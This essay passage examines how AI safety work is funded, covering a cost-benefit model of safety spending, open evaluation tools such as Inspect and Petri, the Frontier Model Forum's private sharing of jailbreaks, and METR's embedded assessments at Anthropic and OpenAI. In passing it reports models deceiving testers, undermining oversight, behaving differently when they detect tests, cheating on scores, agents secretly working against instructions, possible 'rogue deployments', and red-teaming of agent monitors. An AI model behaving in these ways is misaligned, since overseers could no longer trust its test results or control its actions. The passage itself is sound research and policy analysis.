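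Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random from a range. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of runs and zero in 33%. In the runs where it was zero, the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. For the United States, 1% of GDP would be over $310 billion a year, which Jones told Gilson is far more than anyone spends now.

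However, the baseline result is inconsistent with its own assumptions. Jones puts American GDP at about $85,000 per person, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years comes to roughly $134,000 each. That spending lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. If a life is valued at $10 million, the reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, a quarter of what it costs. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures income in ten-year blocks but values a life at 180 single years of consumption, which overvalues lives by a factor of about ten.

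With consistent units, the baseline assumptions would justify no spending, so the case for large budgets depends on a higher risk or more effective spending. If the risk is raised to 5%, the lower of the median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, and everything else stays the same, the best level of spending is about 8% of GDP a year.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even if the risk is at the low end of experts' estimates. Actual spending on safety research is close to zero. But the 10% figure assumes that paying it would remove the risk completely, which nobody knows how to do, so it is better read as an upper limit on worthwhile spending than as a budget.

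Neither estimate identifies research projects on which hundreds of billions of dollars would be well spent. Jones assumes a figure for how effective spending would be across a vast national effort, and the first few projects could be much more effective than that. The sabotage detector described at the start of this section is worth building for $10 million, whatever the right share of GDP to spend is.

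Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research. A tax would make every chip buyer contribute, including companies that would otherwise free ride. It would also make computing power more expensive for safety researchers, unless the government exempted them.

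## Open safety tools and information shared only among companies

A company can share its safety work with everyone or with only a few other companies. Software for testing AI models is often a public good, because anyone may download, use and change the code without paying. Companies often share warnings about new ways to attack AI models only within a small group, which makes those warnings a club good.

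### Three sets of open tools

Inspect is software for testing language models. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the British government, released it in May 2024. VIPS's *Inspect AI*, a guide from an engineering college, describes its main parts. A dataset holds the tasks. A solver sets how the model tackles each one, in a single reply or over many steps with tools. A scorer grades the result, for instance by comparing it with a stored answer or asking another model to judge it. To find out whether a model can break into computers, a researcher could load 50 practice break-ins, let the model type commands inside a sealed-off system, and count how often it retrieves a hidden file. Inspect logs each run, so other people can check what happened.

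British taxpayers paid for Inspect, UK AISI's software for testing AI models. Its MIT licence lets anyone use, change or sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. Inspect's creator, J. J. Allaire, has since founded Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software and now includes Inspect among its tools, but UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), released in September, still lists the institute as the author. More than 240 people have contributed code, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, dropped its own testing software after a three-month trial of Inspect, because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR, an evaluator funded by donations, built its own open platform on top of Inspect and contributes improvements to Inspect itself.

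Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates the search for bad behaviour in AI models. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation, such as an AI assistant discovering fraud at the company that uses it. An "auditor" model then acts out the situation with the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception, flattery and cooperation with harmful requests. In Anthropic's first trial, researchers ran 111 such instructions on 14 leading models and elicited deception and attempts to undermine human oversight.

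Anthropic paid for Petri through a fellowship programme and released it as open source. It has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK institute made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Models can often detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently, so an add-on to Petri's third version runs the tests with the instructions and surrounding software the model would have in real use. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs.

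ROOST, short for Robust Open Online Safety Tools, is a nonprofit that deals with the harm people do to each other on online platforms, increasingly with AI's help. Its two main tools are Osprey and Coop. Osprey checks a platform's activity against rules as it happens. For example, a rule might flag any account less than a day old that sends the same link to a hundred strangers. Analysts investigate the pattern and write new rules. Coop queues suspicious posts and accounts for human reviewers, and compares images with digital fingerprints of known child abuse material. When a reviewer confirms a case, Coop helps the platform act on it and file the report that American law requires. Better software could make those reports more useful. ROOST notes that in 2024 more than 8% of the technology industry's reports to the American clearinghouse had too little information for it to work out where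 the offence took place or which police force to tell.

Bloomberg's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025) put ROOST's initial funding at more than $27 million, from an initiative of Alphabet, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord. ROOST releases both tools under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is about as permissive as Inspect's. Bluesky, Discord and Matrix use Osprey, according to ROOST's *Safety for Everyone*, and it can handle around 100 million events a day.

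### Why companies give tools away

Discord built Osprey and donated it to ROOST, but ROOST had to buy the code for its other tool, Coop, from Cove, which had sold it as a commercial product. Discord runs a chat service, so it loses little if other platforms get better at catching spammers, whereas Cove's business was the software itself. Companies can therefore be willing to donate tools that support what they sell, even if no company would give away the product itself.

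A company that gives a tool away may also benefit when others improve it. ROOST planned Osprey's next features after watching analysts at Discord and Bluesky use it. Changing a rule in the first version meant editing code, so ROOST decided to let analysts change rules through a graphical interface. Discord will benefit from that work without paying for all of it.

A free tool can also become an industry standard, which helps the company that designed it. Anthropic's staff know Petri well and have already used it on their own models. As discussed earlier, companies may prefer tests that are easy to pass, but anyone can read Petri's code and add harder situations.

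Anthropic said it gave Petri to Meridian Labs so that people across the industry would see the results as neutral and credible. This is Hansmann's argument about trust, applied to software. Anthropic gains some credibility by giving up control, because few people would be impressed by a good score for Claude on a test that Anthropic controlled, and rivals might refuse to use the test.

These motives show that private companies will sometimes supply open safety tools. Anthropic wanted a way to audit its own models, and once it had one, releasing the code took little extra effort. Companies are more likely to undersupply the work that follows a release, because most of it benefits other people.

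### Keeping a tool working

Suppose a software update breaks a test that ten organisations use. A proper repair would cost $10,000, while each organisation could patch its own copy for $3,000. No organisation would save money by paying for the proper repair alone. Unless they share the cost or a donor pays it, the ten organisations spend $30,000 on patches, three times the cost of the repair.

Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests for Inspect, has had this kind of trouble. The UK institute launched it in November 2024 with the Vector Institute in Canada and Arcadia Impact, a British nonprofit that manages it. Most of the tests began as research code, which the original researchers had little reason to maintain. In autumn 2025 Arcadia Impact appealed for $50,000 on Manifund, a charitable funding site. By then the collection had more than 90 tests, and its users included the British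 and American governments' AI institutes, METR and the research organisation RAND.

Arcadia Impact had asked the UK institute to pay for the equivalent of 3 full-time staff, up from 1.5. Because of budget limits and a new requirement to include value-added tax, it got enough for 1.2. It estimated this would cover about two-thirds of the engineering time needed just to answer bug reports and review outside contributions promptly. That left no time to improve the tests before users ran into trouble.

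Some of the faults were obvious, as when a new version of another organisation's software stopped some tests from working. Others were hard to notice. A test might keep running but measure something slightly different, or a model might get a high score by cheating. Users who did not trust the tests checked them separately, so several organisations repeated the same work. Unnoticed errors are especially worrying in a safety test, because a wrong result might lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

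The appeal reached its target. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, gave $10,000, and Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher, gave the last $20,000, each from a budget that donors had entrusted to him. Both thought a larger funder should take over, and Hobbhahn suggested funding of hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

Arcadia Impact had a reason to make the shortage look serious, and its supporting statements describe its service more favorably. One contributor wrote that reviews usually came within 24 hours. The collection has also kept growing, to more than 200 tests. But every new test needs upkeep, and Arcadia Impact had to ask individual grantmakers for $50,000 even though two governments relied on the tool.

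Documentation is easy to neglect for the same reason. Once a team has worked out how to run untrusted code safely, or how to keep track of thousands of calls to a model, writing the solution down mainly helps other teams. The UK AISI playbook is an attempt to document the systems that surround Inspect. The institute says serious evaluation teams have each had to develop these systems from scratch.

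Money does not always solve the maintenance problem quickly. In May 2026, 15 months after its launch, ROOST had not hired any full-time engineers for its development team, though it was advertising for them and had received many contributions from volunteers. It had raised more than $27 million, so a lack of cash was probably not the immediate difficulty, although it may have intended the money to last for years. Coop, Cove's finished product, had a commercial design that made it hard for small organisations to run on their own computers, and it still needed a good deal of engineering work before outsiders could easily use it. ROOST released version 1.0 of Coop in June 2026.

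### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its members fund it through fees and their representatives make up its board, according to its *Our mission*. Although it is a nonprofit, it is closer to the trade associations and country clubs Weisbrod describes than to a charity. It does publish some of its work, including guidance on safety practices.

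In March 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about flaws in AI models, threats and dangerous capabilities. Flaws include jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Threats include signs that someone is trying to steal a model, and dangerous capabilities include help with making biological weapons. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), members may use what they learn only for safety purposes, such as improving safeguards, tests and security.

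Suppose one member finds that a strangely worded request gets its model to explain how to make a toxin. The same wording may well work on other companies' models. If the member reports it through the Forum, the others can try it on their own models and train them to refuse.

The members can pay for the channel without charity because they can keep others out. If it costs $3 million a year to run and saves each of the six members $1 million, each can pay a $500,000 fee and still come out $500,000 ahead. A company that refuses to pay gets no warnings, so it cannot free ride.

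A fee cannot make members candid, however. A company could pay its share, read everyone else's warnings and keep quiet about its own failures, though the others might notice because there are only six members. The Forum also says that companies will stop sharing if they fear fines, lawsuits or losing a competitive advantage, so its lawyers spent about a year working out legal protections before the agreement.

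Competition law is a particular worry because rivals that exchange information can look like a cartel. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Such guidance would cost taxpayers very little and might do more than a grant to encourage this kind of sharing.

Members also have a commercial reason to cooperate. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect rivals that train models on the outputs of American ones. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026) cites an official estimate that this practice, called distillation, costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in lost profits. Meserole argues that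 distillation is also a safety problem, because the copy gets the original's abilities without its safeguards. That may be true, but the lost profits alone would be enough to make the companies want to work together.

The Frontier Model Forum says that its information sharing has led to concrete safety improvements at member companies. Its *Progress Update* mentions collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, but gives no count of warnings shared or flaws fixed. Although members can judge whether the fee is worth paying, the public has no way to check whether this sharing makes AI much safer.

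### Who is left out

According to a 2024 copy of the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a company that wants to join must show that it can build or widely deploy frontier models, has procedures that could delay an unsafe release, and will support the Forum financially for at least three years. Just Security notes that neither SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, nor any startup or smaller company is a member. None of the three developers that received failing grades from the Future of Life Institute, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, belongs to the Forum. Because the Forum requires members to have safety procedures already, it will tend to exclude the companies that most need its help.

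Security is a good reason to keep the club small. A working jailbreak is as useful to an attacker as to a developer, and the attacker can use it at once, while the developer may need weeks to fix the model. Every extra recipient also makes a leak more likely. If each had an independent 1% chance of leaking a particular warning, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6% with six recipients and 70% with 120. At least one AI security group is that large. Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (Cawley, 2026, *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*), and by August it had more than 120 members (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*).

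But attackers can choose which model to attack. If the six members all fix a flaw and a seventh developer never hears of it, an attacker can use the seventh developer's model. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, makes this argument in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its researchers measured how much it would cost to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and ranked them from least to most secure. For the public, the cost of jailbreaking the cheapest model matters more than the average cost, provided that model is capable enough to do serious harm.

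Outsiders can also have trouble warning companies about flaws. Adam Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks. He leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the large developers before release, yet he has found that companies dispute how serious a flaw is and do not promise to fix it. So a developer outside the group that shares information may not learn of a flaw, and a member of the group may not act on one that an outsider found.

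The best policy probably depends on the information. Instructions that would help someone make a weapon should stay secret permanently. For an ordinary jailbreak, a company could privately tell every affected developer, including those outside the Forum, give them some weeks to fix it, and then publish. Security researchers have long handled software flaws this way. The Forum said in February 2026 that it planned to try sharing information with other frontier AI companies. It also wants to share tools that are too sensitive to publish, which would extend the club without making its contents public.

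Some information about jailbreaks is safe to publish straight away. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported that the Forum proposed a public system in November 2026 for rating how serious jailbreaks are. The system grades a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker can do, how broadly it works and how easy it is to use. It is modelled on the scoring system that security teams already use for software flaws. An agreed scale could settle some of the disputes that Gleave describes, because a company would find it harder to dismiss a flaw with a high score, though the score would not oblige the company to act.

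### Grants in cash and in credits

The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, which pays for research by outsiders. The fund began in late 2023 with over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the McGovern and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences and the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, a different organisation from Meridian Labs, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing.

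The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals. They received more than $5 million in total, or about $450,000 each. Two are about groups of interacting AI agents, and another, at Apollo Research, is meant to detect an agent that is secretly working against its instructions. These three projects are close to topics on which Delaney and colleagues had found no company papers, so the grants may well have paid for work that companies would not have done themselves. Most of the others deal with biological or cyber risks, which companies already have more reason to study. The Forum plans to spend the rest of the fund on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles.

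Member fees pay for the private channel, while the research fund needed money from philanthropists. This is roughly what the theory predicts, since much of the benefit of the research goes to people outside the six companies. The fund is also small, with an original total well under half of what ROOST raised for online safety tools. The Forum turned down about nine in ten proposals, but some were presumably weak, so the rejection rate does not measure how much good research went unfunded.

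Other company grants come as credits for the company's own services. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offered up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The credits are for Tinker, the company's service for training these models further.

This lets researchers study what happens after a model's release, when its developer can no longer control it. They could train a model to refuse dangerous requests, then measure how much more training it takes to undo the refusals, as an attacker would. If the model soon gives expert help with a weapon, its safeguards had only hidden the ability, but if it still cannot, it may lack the knowledge. The company also suggests filtering dangerous material out of training data, and testing whether training a model on one narrow bad habit makes it behave badly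 in general. Outsiders usually cannot run such experiments on a closed model because they lack access to its weights.

If the company has idle chips, giving away credits worth $50,000 at list price may cost it only a fraction of that, but if its chips are all busy, it gives up sales. Researchers who use the credits also learn to use its product, and some may later become paying customers. The company had recently released two open-weight models, so it has a direct interest in ways to make such models safer. It would also benefit from reassuring answers, though its list of topics includes measuring the worst that a model could do after release.

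Credits are worth their face value to researchers only if the researchers would otherwise have bought that much of the same service. Someone who needs $15,000 of computing and $35,000 for an assistant's wages can use credits only for the computing. Credits suit experiments that consist mostly of training models, and are much less useful for interviews, studies of how people use chatbots, or maintaining software. The $50,000 that Inspect Evals raised was for engineers' wages.

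## METR, an evaluator funded by donations

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the closest match in AI safety to the voluntary organisations that Weisbrod described. It is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies what the most advanced AI models can do and whether their developers could lose control of them. It publishes its findings for anyone to use. According to METR's *Updates*, it began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate nonprofit in December 2023.

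METR's best-known finding is that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. A government planning regulation and a student choosing a career can both use this trend without leaving less of it for the other. METR could have sold the figures to subscribers, as Weisbrod's private employment agency sold its list of vacancies, but then fewer people would have benefited. METR's *Why donate?* describes a randomised trial in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped their productivity. A company that sells those tools would have had little reason to pay for the trial.

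### Donors, staff and rules on money

Donations pay for nearly all of METR's work. Its first large grant came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED. METR also lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK AI Security Institute among its funders. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. This mix of public and private money fits Weisbrod's theory, in which donors fill a gap left by government, less well than it fits the view that governments and nonprofits depend on each other.

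In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It has about 35 employees, according to *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). If each costs $500,000 a year, including overheads, $71 million would pay for them for about four years.

In an earlier post, METR's founder Elizabeth Barnes wrote that the main constraint on its work was hiring excellent researchers and engineers, and that the amount METR could raise partly limited hiring because AI companies were offering such high pay. More money can therefore produce more evaluation, at least when the new hires would otherwise have done less useful work.

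METR takes no money from AI companies. At the time of Barnes's post, it was open to gifts from their employees if the donors were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. METR also promises to remove conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments.

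METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which they normally charge for. A theft gave outsiders some idea of what this free use is worth. In March 2026 attackers stole a key to METR's account with one developer and used it for three weeks. METR (2026) reported in *Update on Security at METR* that they had consumed about $600,000 worth of credits, all of which the developer had given to METR for free. METR was slow to notice partly because the account had no spending limit, since METR wasn't paying for it.

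METR could use donations to buy tokens for models already on sale, which would leave it no more indebted to the developer than any other customer. But it can't buy access to unreleased models. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it such access for its first Frontier Risk Report. Nobody could have established the report's main conclusion from public models alone. That conclusion, summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without people's knowledge.

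Access also means that METR has to spend some of its donors' money on guarding companies' secrets, which it could not responsibly see otherwise. It now holds business secrets, such as training methods and release dates, and the outputs of unreleased models, which make it a target for thieves. In May 2026 a second group of attackers spent weeks probing its systems. METR has since hired a security lead and plans to hire a full-time security engineer.

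### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

Until recently METR worked for Anthropic on much weaker terms. It has reviewed several of Anthropic's published risk reports, in which the company argues that the dangers from its models are low or under control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had to base their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the company's internal report alone. Anthropic had the right to block the review or cut any part of it, but did neither.

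A veto makes a review less informative even if the company never uses it. If a company invites ten reviews and blocks the three worst, readers see seven fairly favourable reviews and can't know about the others. An evaluator that expects a veto may also soften its criticism to avoid one.

Anthropic changed the terms on 15 October 2026. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. This makes METR an embedded evaluator, meaning an outside evaluator whose staff have continuing access inside the company. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, desks and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the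 consulting firm Accenture.

Anthropic's reason for the arrangement is that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help criminals or competitors. Outside evaluators can look at that information on the public's behalf and publish their conclusions.

METR decides what to conclude, and Anthropic cannot veto its reports. Anthropic can require redactions within categories of sensitive information agreed in advance, and it decides whether a particular fact belongs in one of them. METR has the right to tell readers when Anthropic has removed something and whether a finding depends on it. For example, if METR learned how much computing power went into a new model, Anthropic could keep the figure out of the report, but METR could still write that its conclusion rests partly on the redacted figure.

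### Is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

METR's most important use of this kind of access so far was to find out whether Anthropic's AI models are speeding up the development of better models. If they are, each improvement could speed up the next, and dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than governments and safety researchers expect.

METR staff worked on the question at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, mostly before the company announced the new arrangement. Their combined effort equalled that of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They also saw measures of training progress and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. Anthropic did not pay METR but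 gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence comes from an index that combines models' scores on many tests into one scale. METR estimated that Anthropic's best score on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

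The answer also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR presented two possible explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later improvement look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than other companies do, in which case Anthropic's scores alone are the better guide.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, but said this was substantially uncertain. For example, if progress rose from 10 points a year to 20, AI would account for about 8 of the extra 10 points, and other factors, such as more computing power, would account for the other 2.

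Outsiders would have had trouble reaching this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that ability had jumped once and the pace had otherwise not changed. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend. He adds that METR's team had not expected so much acceleration. One of its researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

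However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Mowshowitz notes that the missing parts include an analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that it had been free to share its broadest conclusions.

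Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". As with unpublished safety research, outsiders can't tell whether safety or commercial advantage mattered more, since either would be reason enough to keep the information from rivals.

The redactions matter more because METR found the hidden evidence hard to interpret. METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible readings, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about how to combine it. Another expert might have read the same data differently, but no outside expert can check METR's interpretation.

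A donor to METR therefore faces a form of Hansmann's contract failure. The donor can read the report but can't tell how well the redacted evidence supports it. METR's nonprofit status gives the donor some protection against careless work done to save money. But it doesn't stop an evaluator from softening a conclusion to stay on good terms with the company, because the reward would be continued access rather than a share of a surplus.

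### The difference between two versions of a report

METR also compared what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less definite in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible.

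METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are consistent with 1.97, but a reader of the public report could easily have assumed 1.3.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. METR's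 review may have influenced that decision, but Anthropic had plenty of its own evidence and might have reached it anyway.

### What donations bought, and what Anthropic controlled

The assessment was cheap. Two and a half people working for 11 weeks is a little over half a year of one person's time. At $500,000 a year, that comes to about $270,000, excluding security and the free tokens. At that price, METR's $71 million would pay for more than 250 such assessments.

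METR couldn't carry out nearly that many, because each one needs a company to open its internal records. Donations paid for the analysis, but Anthropic decided whether METR could do it and how much of the evidence it could publish. A grant ten times larger would not have restored any of the redacted pages, though an order from a legislature might. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz endorses the idea. A subpoena would cost the public very little, but Congress would have to keep the commercially sensitive material confidential.

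Money can still improve evaluations that a company has agreed to. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, told a conference in October that evaluators need the right expertise and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. She added that testing a model alone may miss what it can do as an agent, since better surrounding software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Testing the complete agent is expensive, so a larger budget would help.

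Some of METR's work benefits the companies more directly than it benefits the public. In March 2026 one of its employees spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October METR announced a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with a researcher from the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. A company has good reason to pay for such tests itself, because it can fix what the testers find. If it would otherwise have hired a security firm for similar tests, METR's donors saved it the fee. When METR does the testing, outsiders also learn something about how well companies monitor their AI agents, and a donor should judge the grant mainly by that benefit.

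### OpenAI's evaluators and its dismissed researchers

OpenAI made similar arrangements in mid-November 2026. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies AI models' behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that studies their inner workings.

| | Anthropic's terms for an earlier METR review | Anthropic's terms from October 2026 | OpenAI's terms from November 2026 |
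|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator can see | The internal risk report | Much of what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Information within an agreed scope |
| Who controls publication | Anthropic could veto it | METR, with no company veto | The evaluators, though OpenAI can request delays |
| What the company can redact | Anything | Material in agreed categories, as judged by Anthropic | Confidential information |

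METR appears to have broader access at Anthropic, while OpenAI has divided access among more evaluators. Several evaluators are less likely to all miss the same problem, and if OpenAI lost the goodwill of one, it would still have the others. But a narrow scope can keep each evaluator from seeing how the parts they examine relate to one another. The right to request a delay may also matter, since a warning about a model is much less useful after its release.

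Both arrangements also depend on employees being willing to talk. Internal data are rarely clear without explanation, and an evaluator may not know which file to ask for until an employee mentions it. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press described the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

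The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. A company needs rules about secrets, including with evaluators. But whichever side is right about these three, employees who don't know the limits and think a mistake could get them fired will tell an evaluator less. Companies could easily reduce that fear by agreeing in writing what staff may tell an embedded evaluator, and by letting the evaluator talk to them without a manager present.

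### Is METR independent enough?

SE Gyges argued in September 2026, a month before Anthropic announced its terms, that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company. In November, Bak-Coleman (2026) made a broader argument about all the organisations that offer to evaluate AI companies, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*.

Gyges's most serious objection concerns personal relationships. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and argues that METR would probably have to withdraw by the same standard.

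METR is open about these ties, but readers still can't know how much to discount its findings. METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, includes a sensible test. Staff should imagine publishing a conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman thinks many outsiders would. He asks how people would feel if charities backed by investors in BP and Shell had set up the organisations that inspect oil companies.

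Donations could reduce this problem. METR could keep staff off assessments of companies where they have close friends, and hire others to do that work. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly, which would cost a tiny part of $71 million. But many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them have worked at AI companies or alongside their staff. A rule that excluded everyone with such a connection might leave METR with evaluators whom the companies could easily mislead.

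The objection about donors concerns METR's indirect funding links to Anthropic. Gyges says that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND, and that the programme's money came from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects there was a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

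METR's rules do not cover this case, since they exclude gifts from companies and their employees but not from charities whose backers hold shares. Still, $10 million is about a seventh of what METR raised in six months, so METR could probably survive without it. It is also unclear which findings these donors would prefer. A shareholder might prefer reassuring ones, while someone who gives to AI safety because they fear a catastrophe might prefer alarming ones. Salamon's idea of voluntary failure covers both, because the donors' preferences would shape what the public gets.

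Bak-Coleman also traces how staff move between companies, charities and evaluators. For example, Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was earlier a founding adviser to Transluce. OpenAI's four evaluators may therefore be less separate than they appear. A link between two evaluators is less concerning than a link between an evaluator and the company it assesses, but it makes their agreement less convincing.

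The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations that includes METR and Transluce, has published an open letter proposing conditions for embedded evaluation. One is that AI companies should rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". If companies accepted this condition, they would find it harder to choose an evaluator they controlled. Bak-Coleman replies that an organisation cannot declare itself independent. He is right that the signatories can't use the letter to show they meet their own condition. An outside body would have to judge that, using published information about their donors, staff and former employers.

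METR's record is better evidence of its independence from Anthropic than its rules or its critics' diagrams, because it has twice criticised the company in ways that an evaluator that only wanted to please it would not have. In May 2026 it published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). The review found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. In November METR said publicly that Anthropic's August wording had been less informative than it could have been.

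But neither finding hurt Anthropic much. Investors may even welcome news that a company is improving its products twice as fast as before. A finding that led Anthropic to delay a profitable model would be a much harder test.

Gyges is also right that METR is small. Anthropic employs thousands of people, and six embedded evaluators cannot follow what all of them do. But the November assessment counts against Gyges's claim that METR could not even record what Anthropic was doing, since a few people answered one important question in 11 weeks. They managed this because they chose a narrow question and Anthropic helped them. Finding a problem that nobody at the company had mentioned would take many more people, whom donations can pay for.

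METR's disclosures, the Forum's condition and larger donations do not answer the objection that Anthropic can end the arrangement. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners work for the government, and a bank that dislikes their conclusions cannot remove them. METR once described its role far more modestly, saying in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim that it was providing meaningful oversight, and that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude.

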